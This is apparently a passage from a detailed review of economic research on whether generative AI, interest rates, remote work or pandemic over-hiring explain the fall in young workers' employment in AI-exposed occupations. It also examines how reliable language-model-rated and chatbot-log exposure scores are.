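The case for interest rates comes mainly from *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, which sells AI. They analyzed 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure score as the payroll study. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022. By the summer of 2023 it had raised them by more than 5 percentage points, according to *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (Axios, 2026).

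Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that AI could not have reduced employment that quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch its version of ChatGPT for companies, with assurances about data security, until that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees were using AI to produce goods or services. This makes it hard to blame AI for the first half of the decline, but AI could still have caused the second half.

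A general hiring slowdown can show up at ages 22 to 25 because workers age out of that group and fewer new ones replace them. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 22–25 group loses its 25-year-olds and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks from 400 to 300. The 26–30 group loses 100 people at the top and gains 100 at the bottom, so it stays at 500. A hiring freeze across all ages therefore cuts the youngest group by 25 percent and leaves the other groups the same size.

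That arithmetic applies to every occupation, so it creates a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs only if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet say it did. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, the sectors they consider most sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They also find that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones.

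The postings evidence is incomplete too, because it tracks only exposed postings, and other postings also slowed after the pandemic recovery. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to score the AI exposure of 9.4 million postings from the same data provider, Lightcast. Average exposure rose until early 2022 and fell through 2023, but employers' shift toward less exposed kinds of job appears only after the third quarter of 2023. That timing is late for an effect of the first interest rate rises but about right for an effect of company versions of AI tools.

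Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that postings for exposed jobs fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. In the payroll records, however, hiring in exposed jobs fell less than in other jobs during the pandemic.

### Unemployment claims and the federal funds rate

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, use unemployment benefit claims instead. For 22 broad occupation groups, they estimate the probability that a worker is claiming benefits in a given state and month, from January 2015 to October 2025. This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed work, such as computing, than in barely exposed work, such as construction. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. In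 the most exposed groups, risk rose before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterwards, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if AI were putting people out of work.

GitHub's Copilot, an older AI tool that completes programmers' code, probably doesn't explain the early rise. It became publicly available in June 2022, but risk also rose early in legal and office support work, where few people would have used it.

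Frank and colleagues then add interest rates to the regression. When the regression contains only a term for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, that term is large and highly significant. Once they also let the effect of exposure vary with the federal funds rate, the Fed's main policy rate, the post-ChatGPT terms are no longer significant and explain almost nothing.

This shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates caused the decline. Rates climbed steeply during 2022 and stayed high, so the period of high rates nearly coincides with the period since ChatGPT's release. Anything else that built up in 2022 and lasted would also track the federal funds rate. The end of pandemic over-hiring is an obvious candidate, especially because unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release was close to its pre-pandemic level. Over-hiring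 explains the payroll gap less well, because the gap fell well below its earlier level.

People who have never held a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so these records miss most of the graduates whom employers may have stopped hiring. To cover them, Frank and colleagues use 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gaps opened before ChatGPT's release.

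Frank and colleagues also find that graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that language models can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT. By contrast, a Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that initial employment of the most AI-exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent. Frank and colleagues leave out anyone who found no job within three years, so they may miss some of the worst outcomes.

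### What the interest-rate measure can rule out

In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) responded to the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They compared occupations' AI exposure with estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy, and found a negative correlation. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. They also split occupations at the median of interest-rate sensitivity. In both halves, employment among young workers fell more in the jobs most exposed to AI than on average.

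Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues to support the opposite conclusion, because it found that monetary shocks do the most harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But that work dates from 2020, so by "easy to automate" Zens and colleagues can hardly have meant the writing and coding that chatbots do.

The measure also has serious limits as evidence for the Stanford paper. It groups occupations more coarsely than the exposure scores do, and it covers workers of all ages together. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that it is based on policy changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Controlling for it hardly changes the payroll gap, which shows that the rate rises did not hurt young software developers in the same way as bricklayers. This result is much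 less informative about whether higher rates made banks, consultancies and software companies stop recruiting.

The same note dates the decline to 2024 once the researchers control for changes at each firm. A 2024 start fits an AI explanation better than one in late 2022, because companies had more time to adopt the technology. However, the 2024 date comes from the firm-adjusted regressions, which were very sensitive to the later data repairs.

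### Tucker's government records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau study, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government tabulations of jobs and hires that don't depend on which companies buy ADP's services. The indicators don't record occupations, so Tucker compares combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, and ranks them by AI exposure. A young cleaner at an insurance company therefore counts as exposed, while a programmer at a supermarket chain probably does not.

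Hires of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed cells dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the following ten quarters, regression-adjusted employment of this age group fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of cells, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Tucker finds that the drop in hires was the main cause of the fall in employment. The pattern appears in most sectors, so finance and technology alone don't produce it.

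The *rate* of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees to divide by. A cell with 100 young employees that hires 20 people a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it later has 88 young employees and hires 17.6 people a year, the rate is 20 percent again, even though there are fewer hires and fewer jobs.

Of these studies, Tucker's dating of the decline best supports an AI explanation. Compared with older workers in the same industries, the number of jobs young people gained from expanding employers and the number they gained by replacing leavers both fell abruptly at ChatGPT's release. The same comparisons also contain some evidence of shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic, which Tucker suggests may be due to remote work and rising education levels. The immediacy of the drop counts slightly against an AI explanation because,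 as Iscenko and Curto Millet pointed out, hardly any employer was ready to replace staff with AI in the winter of 2022.

To measure the role of interest rates, Tucker uses local projections and a historical decomposition. The Fed raises rates when prices and hiring are rising quickly, so a plain comparison of employment with interest rates would mix up the effect of the rates with whatever prompted the Fed to act. Researchers therefore look at monetary surprises, meaning changes in policy that nobody expected. In its usual form, a local projection is a separate regression for each horizon h:

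y_i,t+h − y_i,t−1 = α_i + φ_t + θ_h(E_i × s_t) + ε

Here y is log employment in industry i, E is its AI exposure and s is the surprise in quarter t. The coefficient θ_h measures how much more an exposed industry's employment has changed h quarters after a surprise of a given size. A historical decomposition multiplies each actual surprise by the θ_h for the number of quarters since it occurred, then adds up the results.

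For example, suppose that an unexpected quarter-point rise in interest rates lowers young employment in exposed industries, relative to others, by 0.5 percent after one year and 1 percent after two. If one such rise came two years ago and two more came a year ago, they account for a relative decline of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 percent today. If the actual relative decline is 8 percent, monetary policy explains a quarter of it.

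Tucker also attributes at most a quarter of the relative declines up to the second quarter of 2025 to monetary surprises through 2023. If the same share applied to the 12 percent fall, interest rates would explain at most 3 percentage points of it, and AI and everything else would explain at least 9. Tucker finds that exposed industries are not unusually sensitive to monetary surprises on average, and that these surprises can't explain the sudden fall in hires.

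The method leaves out the part of the rate rises that people expected, which was probably large by late 2022. It also assumes that industries responded to these surprises as they did to earlier ones. The one-quarter figure is therefore an upper estimate for the effect of the surprises and could be too low for monetary policy as a whole.

### Remote work and AI affect the same occupations

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies have mistaken an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its 2021 and 2022 job postings that offered at least one day of it. Across 683 occupations, this measure has a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure.

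In their explanation, companies hire beginners partly because they will become experienced workers. When people work from home, seniors need more time to supervise a beginner and the beginner learns more slowly, so experienced applicants become more attractive to hire. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which sitting near coworkers increased the feedback software engineers received by 18.3 percent. Emanuel's group also attributes 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019 to remote work. According to FlowingData's *Rise in remote work a factor in young worker unemployment* (2026), the group's comparison shows that unemployment in jobs that people can do remotely rose by almost a percentage point among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older workers.

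Lambert and Schindler use records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by around 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on either AI exposure or remote work, when each is analysed separately. When both are included in one regression, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

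A regression that includes both AI exposure and suitability for remote work relies on occupations where the two measures differ. Lawyers can often work from home but score relatively low on AI exposure, while bank tellers and receptionists score high and have to be on site. The measures have a correlation of 0.77, so there are not many such occupations, and the result may depend heavily on which ones a data set covers well.

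Lambert and Schindler also matched companies with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, then compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 with those that had not. The companies that had advertised remote jobs reduced their junior share more in 2023–2025. This is better evidence than an exposure score because it reflects actual remote work, but the study had no similar measure of AI adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so some of the apparent effect of remote work could come from AI.

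Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. The figures are changes since 2019 in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | −0.43 | −0.48 | −1.06 |
| Remote work alone | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| AI exposure, both included | −0.59 | −0.64 | −1.52 |
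| Remote work, both included | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.59 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the data, because online résumés overrepresent some kinds of worker and ADP overrepresents some kinds of employer. They also mention in a footnote that Lambert and Schindler classify hires as junior by job title and work history, while the payroll version uses age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job is therefore junior in the résumé data and senior in the payroll data. Without an analysis that applies the same definition to both datasets, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the samples.

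The payroll result isn't very solid either. The AI coefficient was about as negative in 2018 as in 2022, so 2019 seems to be an unusually high starting point. Measured from 2018, the joint estimate for 2025 would be −0.93 instead of −1.52. Jobs that people can't do at home provide stronger evidence. In these jobs, too, the payroll records show that employment of young workers grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, which remote work can't easily explain.

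The dates don't support the remote-work explanation as clearly as its proponents suggest. The economist David Deming, in his Forked Lightning essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler describe their graph as showing that the junior share dipped in 2020–21 and then broke downward from late 2022. Remote work spread in 2020, so proponents have to explain a delay of about two years, perhaps by the hiring boom in between.

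Some newer studies of young workers lean toward remote work as the explanation. Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, and no consistent harm from AI exposure (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026). Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, but some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was more available (*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, 2026).

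### The same pattern in 2001 and 2008

Generative AI did not exist in 2001, so if a method finds an "AI effect" in the 2001 recession, that effect has another cause. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran this placebo test on the government data that Tucker used. They compared workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44, both in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest. The table gives changes in employment in log points for the 21 states with data for the whole period.

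| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The triple difference is the gap between exposed and other industries among young workers minus the same gap among older workers. It is almost identical in the three periods, so the age pattern, which is the payroll study's best evidence for an effect of AI, also appears in recessions. Young workers' jobs in exposed industries seem to be fragile in general.

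But the recent period was not a recession. Older workers' employment grew in other industries and held steady or grew slightly in exposed ones, whereas it fell in both during the earlier episodes. Meng and Chen calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the recession, and the middle 95 percent of results ran from −8.4 to +8.3. The figure of −17.8 is far outside that range. Anyone who attributes the decline to the business cycle therefore has to explain why a downturn hit young people in exposed industries and hardly anyone else.

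Another test weakens the link to AI specifically. Meng and Chen got a result as extreme as the real one in only about 0.2 percent of cases when they shuffled the exposure scores at random across all industries, but in 12.1 percent when they shuffled them only within broad sectors. Much of the evidence therefore comes from differences between sectors such as finance and retail, which might have diverged for many reasons. Meng and Chen could not determine the role of interest rates because their measure of sensitivity to monetary policy worked poorly.

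### Fewer people getting in

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Atkinson and Yamco, used the monthly Current Population Survey to follow people into and out of work. It found no increase in young people losing jobs in exposed occupations, and job-finding among the unemployed fell about equally in all groups. But among young people entering the workforce, the share who found work in the most exposed occupations within their first month had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed occupations had held steady since ChatGPT's release.

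Atkinson and Yamco say that past business cycles don't show this pattern, which seems to conflict with Meng and Chen. Both could be right, because one study tracks how people enter work and the other counts how many are employed. Atkinson and Yamco also caution that something correlated with exposure, such as education, could be the cause. They calculate that the decline would have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

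Kaymak (2026), in the Cleveland Fed paper *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, agrees that people are not losing AI-exposed jobs faster but finds that unemployed people from those occupations are taking longer to find new work. Atkinson and Yamco did not see this increase in data ending a year earlier.

Even the finding that hiring is responsible for young people's relative decline depends on how one counts hires and departures. Meng and Chen show that if one counts every hire in the government records, departures contribute 19.1 log points to the decline and hires only 4.6. If one counts only hires who are still employed at the end of the quarter, and only departures from jobs that existed at its start, hires contribute 14.8 log points and departures 8.9. The second method excludes people who start and leave within the same quarter.

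### Predictions that separate the explanations

All the explanations predict weak hiring of young office workers after 2022. They differ in where the weakness should appear and how long it should last.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | The gap narrows after rates fall | It kept widening in payroll records to June 2026 |
| Pandemic over-hiring | The decline stops at the pre-pandemic level | True of unemployment claims, false of the payroll gap |
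| Tax change | The decline is limited to US software and research jobs | The payroll gap is nearly as large without computer jobs |
| Remote work | Junior hiring falls in remote-friendly jobs that AI can't do | Supported by résumés and postings, not by payroll records |
| AI | Junior hiring falls in exposed jobs that people must do on site, and the fall grows as AI improves | Supported by payroll records, not by résumés |

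The tax change was to Section 174 of the US tax code, which from 2022 no longer let companies deduct research costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This may well have left some young programmers without a job, but it cannot explain the decline among receptionists or the fall in junior hiring in Britain, Canada and Australia.

Interest rates and over-hiring explain what happened in 2022 and 2023 better than what came later. In the government data, the triple difference averaged −7.6 log points from early 2023 to mid-2025 and −15.6 in the second half of 2025, when rates were already falling. The interest-rate explanation could still hold, because hiring can take a long time to recover, but it becomes less plausible with each further year that the gap widens.

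The effects of remote work and AI are harder to tell apart, since both are still in place. If remote work is the problem, companies that have called their staff back to the office should be hiring beginners again, whether or not they use AI. If AI is the problem, junior hiring should be weakest at companies that use it heavily, including those where everyone works on site. Lambert and Schindler had no measure of companies' AI use, and the ADP records used by the Stanford team don't identify the companies, so neither study could make that comparison.

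## What happens when occupations are scored again for AI exposure

Several studies on both sides of the argument about young workers rank occupations using GPT-4's 2023 ratings of how exposed their tasks are to AI. A different rater would put different jobs in the exposed group, so the estimated effect of AI could change even if the employment data did not.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models score the same tasks using the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which builds its own exposure score, identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. It reports that their averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that they agreed on how to classify 57 to 73 percent of tasks. Disagreement on this scale is not new, since human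 raters and GPT-4 agreed on about 66 percent of tasks in the original study.

Some occupations' scores changed much more than the average. GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* Claude also gave high scores to managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave them very low scores. The rubric is based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes, and it's hard to say what that means for supervising people.

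Yin and colleagues then ran the same difference-in-differences regressions with each set of scores. In data on individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In data on counties, the estimate ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant, depending on which model scored the occupations.

### Levels and rankings

The 3.6-fold spread matters a lot for a headline about the share of jobs at risk, but much less for a difference-in-differences estimate. If a model adds 0.3 to every occupation's score, the regression's date constants absorb the addition and the estimate stays the same. If a model doubles every score, the coefficient halves, but the predicted gap between any two occupations and its statistical significance don't change. Some of a 2.4-fold spread in coefficients can therefore come from differences in units, unless the researchers first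 put the scores on a common scale.

Neither kind of change can turn a negative estimate into a positive one. The sign can change only if the models order or space the occupations differently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study, quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings barely correlate. The county result is still less dramatic than it sounds, because an insignificant positive estimate may be compatible with a small negative effect. Judging the disagreement requires testing whether the two estimates differ significantly from each other, because their separate significance levels don't show this.

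Other rescoring exercises found much more stable rankings. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupation groups. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model, but rank correlations between models were 0.74 to 0.92. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses an index of how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning. The index from its main scoring model correlates at about 0.97 with those from two other models.

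The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues' models had to put each task in one class, so a borderline task counts fully in one class or the other. Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities across the classes, and weighted every model's ratings by the same survey answers about which activities matter in a job. Both choices reduce disagreement between the models. Henseke and colleagues also found that switching between versions of one company's model changed the ratings as much as switching companies.

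Newer models don't necessarily produce better exposure scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that GPT-4's scores describe what a language model could do in early 2023, which is at least the right date for a study of what happened next. Newer models have learned about later AI capabilities from their training data, and probably also about layoffs of programmers. A score that reflects news of those layoffs partly depends on the outcome the regression is supposed to explain. According to the Financial Times, GPT-4's scores also still match measured AI use most closely, although scores from newer models may match future use better.

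### Random error, and error tied to the kind of work

Suppose that an occupation's true exposure is E\* and that a rater records E = E\* + u, where u is an error. If u is random, meaning unrelated both to true exposure and to anything else that affects employment, a regression on the recorded score tends toward

β × Var(E\*) / (Var(E\*) + Var(u))

where β is the true effect and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is always below one, so random error shrinks the estimate toward zero. Economists call this attenuation. It happens because some occupations with high scores don't really have high exposure, which dilutes the comparison.

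The table shows four imaginary occupations. The rater scores office jobs 0.2 too high and hands-on jobs 0.2 too low.

| Occupation | True exposure | Score | Growth if only AI matters | Growth if AI does nothing and office work shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on, low exposure | 0.3 | 0.1 | −3% | 0% |
| Office, low exposure | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3% | −4% |
| Hands-on, high exposure | 0.7 | 0.5 | −7% | 0% |
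| Office, high exposure | 0.7 | 0.9 | −7% | −4% |

When only AI affects growth, each full unit of exposure lowers growth by 10 percentage points. True exposure and the error each have a variance of 0.04, so half the variance in the scores comes from true exposure, and a regression on the scores gives −5 instead of −10. The error here is correlated with office work, but this adds no further bias as long as office work does not itself affect growth.

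In the last column, AI has no effect and office jobs shrink by 4 percent for some other reason, such as remote work. The regression again gives −5. Someone with only the scores and the estimate couldn't tell whether AI's effect was twice the estimate or zero. If office jobs had grown by 4 percent instead, the estimate would be +5. It would also be +5 if AI had its full effect of −10 while something else raised growth in office jobs by 8 points.

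The general formula covers both kinds of error. With ε for everything other than AI that affects growth, and Cov for covariance, which measures how far two things move together, the estimate tends toward

[β(Var(E\*) + Cov(E\*, u)) + Cov(u, ε)] / Var(E)

assuming that true exposure itself is unrelated to ε. The term Cov(u, ε) produces the false effect in the last column. The term Cov(E\*, u) matters when a rater squeezes the scores together, rating highly exposed jobs too low and barely exposed jobs too high. The estimate is then too large, because a small difference in scores stands for a large difference in exposure. It is therefore wrong to assume that a bad score can only hide an effect of AI. Adding more workers to the data doesn't help either, since everyone in an occupation has the same mistaken score.

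### Scores built from chatbot logs

Researchers can also measure exposure by looking at what people use chatbots for, instead of having a model rate it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) does this with a score called "observed exposure". The score combines the O\*NET task lists for about 800 occupations, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what a language model could speed up, and Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. A task adds to an occupation's score if a model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people already use Claude for it. Automated and work-related uses count for more. The score also depends on how much of the occupation's working time each task takes.

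In these records, 68 percent of Claude use was on tasks that the original rubric rated as fully feasible for a chatbot alone, and only 3 percent was on tasks rated as not feasible. This is good evidence that the rubric captures something real about tasks. But observed exposure is calculated partly from the rubric's ratings, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions that uses a similar hybrid score, makes the same point about treating such a score as evidence of adoption.

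Claude's users also differ greatly from the workforce as a whole. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 percent of American workers but account for 32 percent of Claude conversations. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* calculates that the average writer uses Claude 12 times as much as the average worker, and the average lawyer 0.7 times as much. Lawyers may be using other tools.

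In a companion paper that Northwestern University describes, Yin and Burhan Ogut examined how this affects employment estimates. They ran the same regression on American Community Survey data from 2015 to 2024 with ten different exposure scores, all based on Claude or Microsoft Copilot conversations. For six of those scores, the table shows the estimated change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

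| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Copilot conversations | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Claude conversations, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.110 | −0.036 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 | −0.020 |

All ten estimates for the full period are negative, ranging from −0.010 to −0.222, so the largest is 22 times the smallest. Most of that difference comes from the reweighting, which scales each occupation's score by its share of the workforce relative to its share of conversations. Without reweighting, the largest estimate is only 1.9 times the smallest. Even −0.222 is a small effect, about one job for every 450 workers.

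When Yin and Ogut left out the constants for each occupation, four of the seven scores they tried gave positive estimates and three gave negative ones. This is weak evidence against the main results because lasting differences between occupations distort estimates made without those constants.

A more troubling reversal occurs within a single company's data. Scores built in the same way as observed exposure give estimates between −0.076 and −0.098 when they use conversations from Claude's consumer service. When they use traffic from businesses that connect their software to Claude, the estimates are between +0.015 and +0.055, none of them statistically significant. Yin and Ogut attribute this to the two groups of users having different mixes of occupations.

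The right-hand column suggests that user mix is only part of the problem. Dropping the two worst pandemic years from the period before ChatGPT shrinks the estimate for observed exposure from −0.139 to −0.003, a bigger change than reweighting produces, and turns the consumer estimates positive. The paper's main text reports that seven scores all pass the usual check for pre-trends, but a robustness table reports that six of seven fail it. If the table is right, different scores may give different estimates partly because they pick out occupations that were already on different paths.

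Reweighting doesn't necessarily make the figures more accurate. It treats the large share of programmers among Claude's users as a sampling problem, but programmers really do use AI more. In a 2024 survey, 48 percent of computer and mathematical workers had used generative AI at work in the previous month, compared with about 20 percent in manual trades. Reweighting therefore removes some of the adoption that researchers want to measure.

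Surveys avoid that problem by asking workers in all occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in AI use. For example, according to the paper's summary, 76 percent of computer and office machine repairers and 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about double the rates that common scores predict.

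Bick and colleagues also found that classifying chat logs by task puts too many conversations under generic tasks. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, a task in occupations that employ only 1.6 percent of workers. When a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract, for example, the conversation can be counted as an editor's work.

### A score for AI or for desk work

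The problem of the imaginary rater who overrated office jobs also arises with real exposure scores. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared exposure scores for 773 occupations with indices of how much cognitive and manual ability the work needs. The scores included Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 score and Webb's measure of how far the text of AI patents overlaps with job tasks. They also included the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans built in 2021 from people's judgments of how closely AI applications relate to human abilities.

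| Correlation with | GPT-4 score | AIOE | Patent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability index | +0.70 | +0.85 | +0.13 |
| AIOE | +0.86 | 1 | +0.03 |

Occupations that score higher on the GPT-4 score and AIOE pay better, but the association turns negative when cognitive content is held constant. Rai also applied this control to a much-cited finding that wages in high-scoring occupations had begun to diverge from others before ChatGPT existed, and the divergence almost disappeared. Wages can't have been responding to ChatGPT before its release, so the scores must have reflected something else about cognitive work.

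In an exposure-based design, the more exposed occupations are largely those with more cognitive work, so the estimate also picks up any effect of remote work or of a weak job market for graduates. Rai recommends controlling for cognitive content.

Controlling for cognitive content is a sensible check, but like the education control in the payroll study, it may remove part of a real effect. It also makes random error a larger share of the variation that remains in the score. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single model's ratings at 0.75, which means that a quarter of the variation is the rater's own error. With a correlation of 0.70, cognitive content accounts for 49 percent of the GPT-4 score's variation (0.70² = 0.49), so controlling for it leaves 51 percent. If the GPT-4 score is also 0.75 reliable and its error is unrelated to cognitive content, 25 of those 51 points are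 error. The error would then shrink the estimate by about half, instead of by a quarter. If an AI effect disappears after this control, the reason could be confounding or noise in the score.

Webb's patent score doesn't have the cognitive problem, but it dates from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. Rai notes that nobody has tested whether it measures AI exposure well. Webb's score is unrelated to the other two, which might mean that it is free of their bias or that it measures a different technology.

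### When several scores give the same answer

Defenders of exposure-based studies can reply that many of them don't depend on a single score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found declines among young workers in the most exposed occupations with GPT-4's scores and with each of five others. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) ran its analyses with five measures from four research papers. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin herself asks researchers to show the range of estimates across measures.

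The payroll gap also appears with the other raters' scores, so it is unlikely to come from errors in GPT-4's scores for a few large occupations. But agreement between raters can't reveal an error they all share. Henseke and colleagues write each rating as the sum of true exposure, an error common to all raters, and errors specific to one rater. Comparing raters shows the size of the specific errors, but the common error cancels out.

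In Henseke and colleagues' data on British job advertisements, postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to others after 2022, whichever of the nine models' scores were used. When they allowed occupations suited to remote work to follow their own path over time, seven of the nine estimates became significantly positive and the other two were small and negative. A result can therefore hold with all nine models' scores and still depend on which control variables are included.

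The pay gap between more and less exposed British occupations, by contrast, narrowed under all nine models, and the choice of model accounted for only about a twentieth of the uncertainty. But the narrowing began before ChatGPT was released, so even this stable result isn't evidence of an AI effect.

Raters can largely agree on AI exposure and still produce scores that are closely linked to suitability for remote work. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, fourteen models' ratings of AI exposure had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), and the resulting score had a correlation of 0.54 with suitability for remote work.

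Agreement between exposure scores is therefore stronger evidence when the scores have different weaknesses. The GPT-4 score and AIOE have a correlation of 0.86 and both tilt toward cognitive work, so using both is close to running the same test twice. Observed exposure adds information about actual use but reuses part of the original rubric.

For the payroll study, comparisons among similar jobs are more convincing than additional scores. The gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home and among occupations with few graduates, where a bias shared by the scores toward remote-friendly graduate work would have less effect. The split between automation and augmentation also helps, because a bias toward cognitive jobs would not obviously explain why young workers' employment growth slowed only where people hand tasks over to Claude. That split depends on conversations from a single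 platform, so a survey that asked workers in every occupation how they use AI would test it better than another set of model ratings.

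## Danish chatbot users' earnings and hours

Researchers in Denmark can observe who uses AI instead of inferring it from an exposure score. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they use chatbots and whether their employers encourage it, then linked the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and occupation. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on users' earnings or hours and could rule out average effects above 2 percent. Employment of young people has fallen in many exposed Danish occupations, as in the American payroll records, but it has fallen no more at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at others.

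The survey covers 11 occupations in which a chatbot can speed up at least one typical task, including software developers, marketers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. To test whether people who like answering surveys differ from the rest, they randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes raised the response rate by a few percentage points but barely changed the answers.

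### Two comparisons

Chatbot users earn more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9 percent if their employer encourages chatbots and 4 percent if it doesn't, but they already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Economists in the 1990s found a similar premium for workers who used computers. DiNardo and Pischke then found one for workers who used pencils, which cast doubt on whether using computers was what raised pay.

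Humlum and Vestergaard's first difference-in-differences compares the change in chatbot users' earnings after November 2022 with the change for non-users whose employers don't encourage chatbot use. It adjusts for occupation, age, gender and experience. The parallel trends assumption would fail if, for example, people about to be promoted were keener to try new tools.

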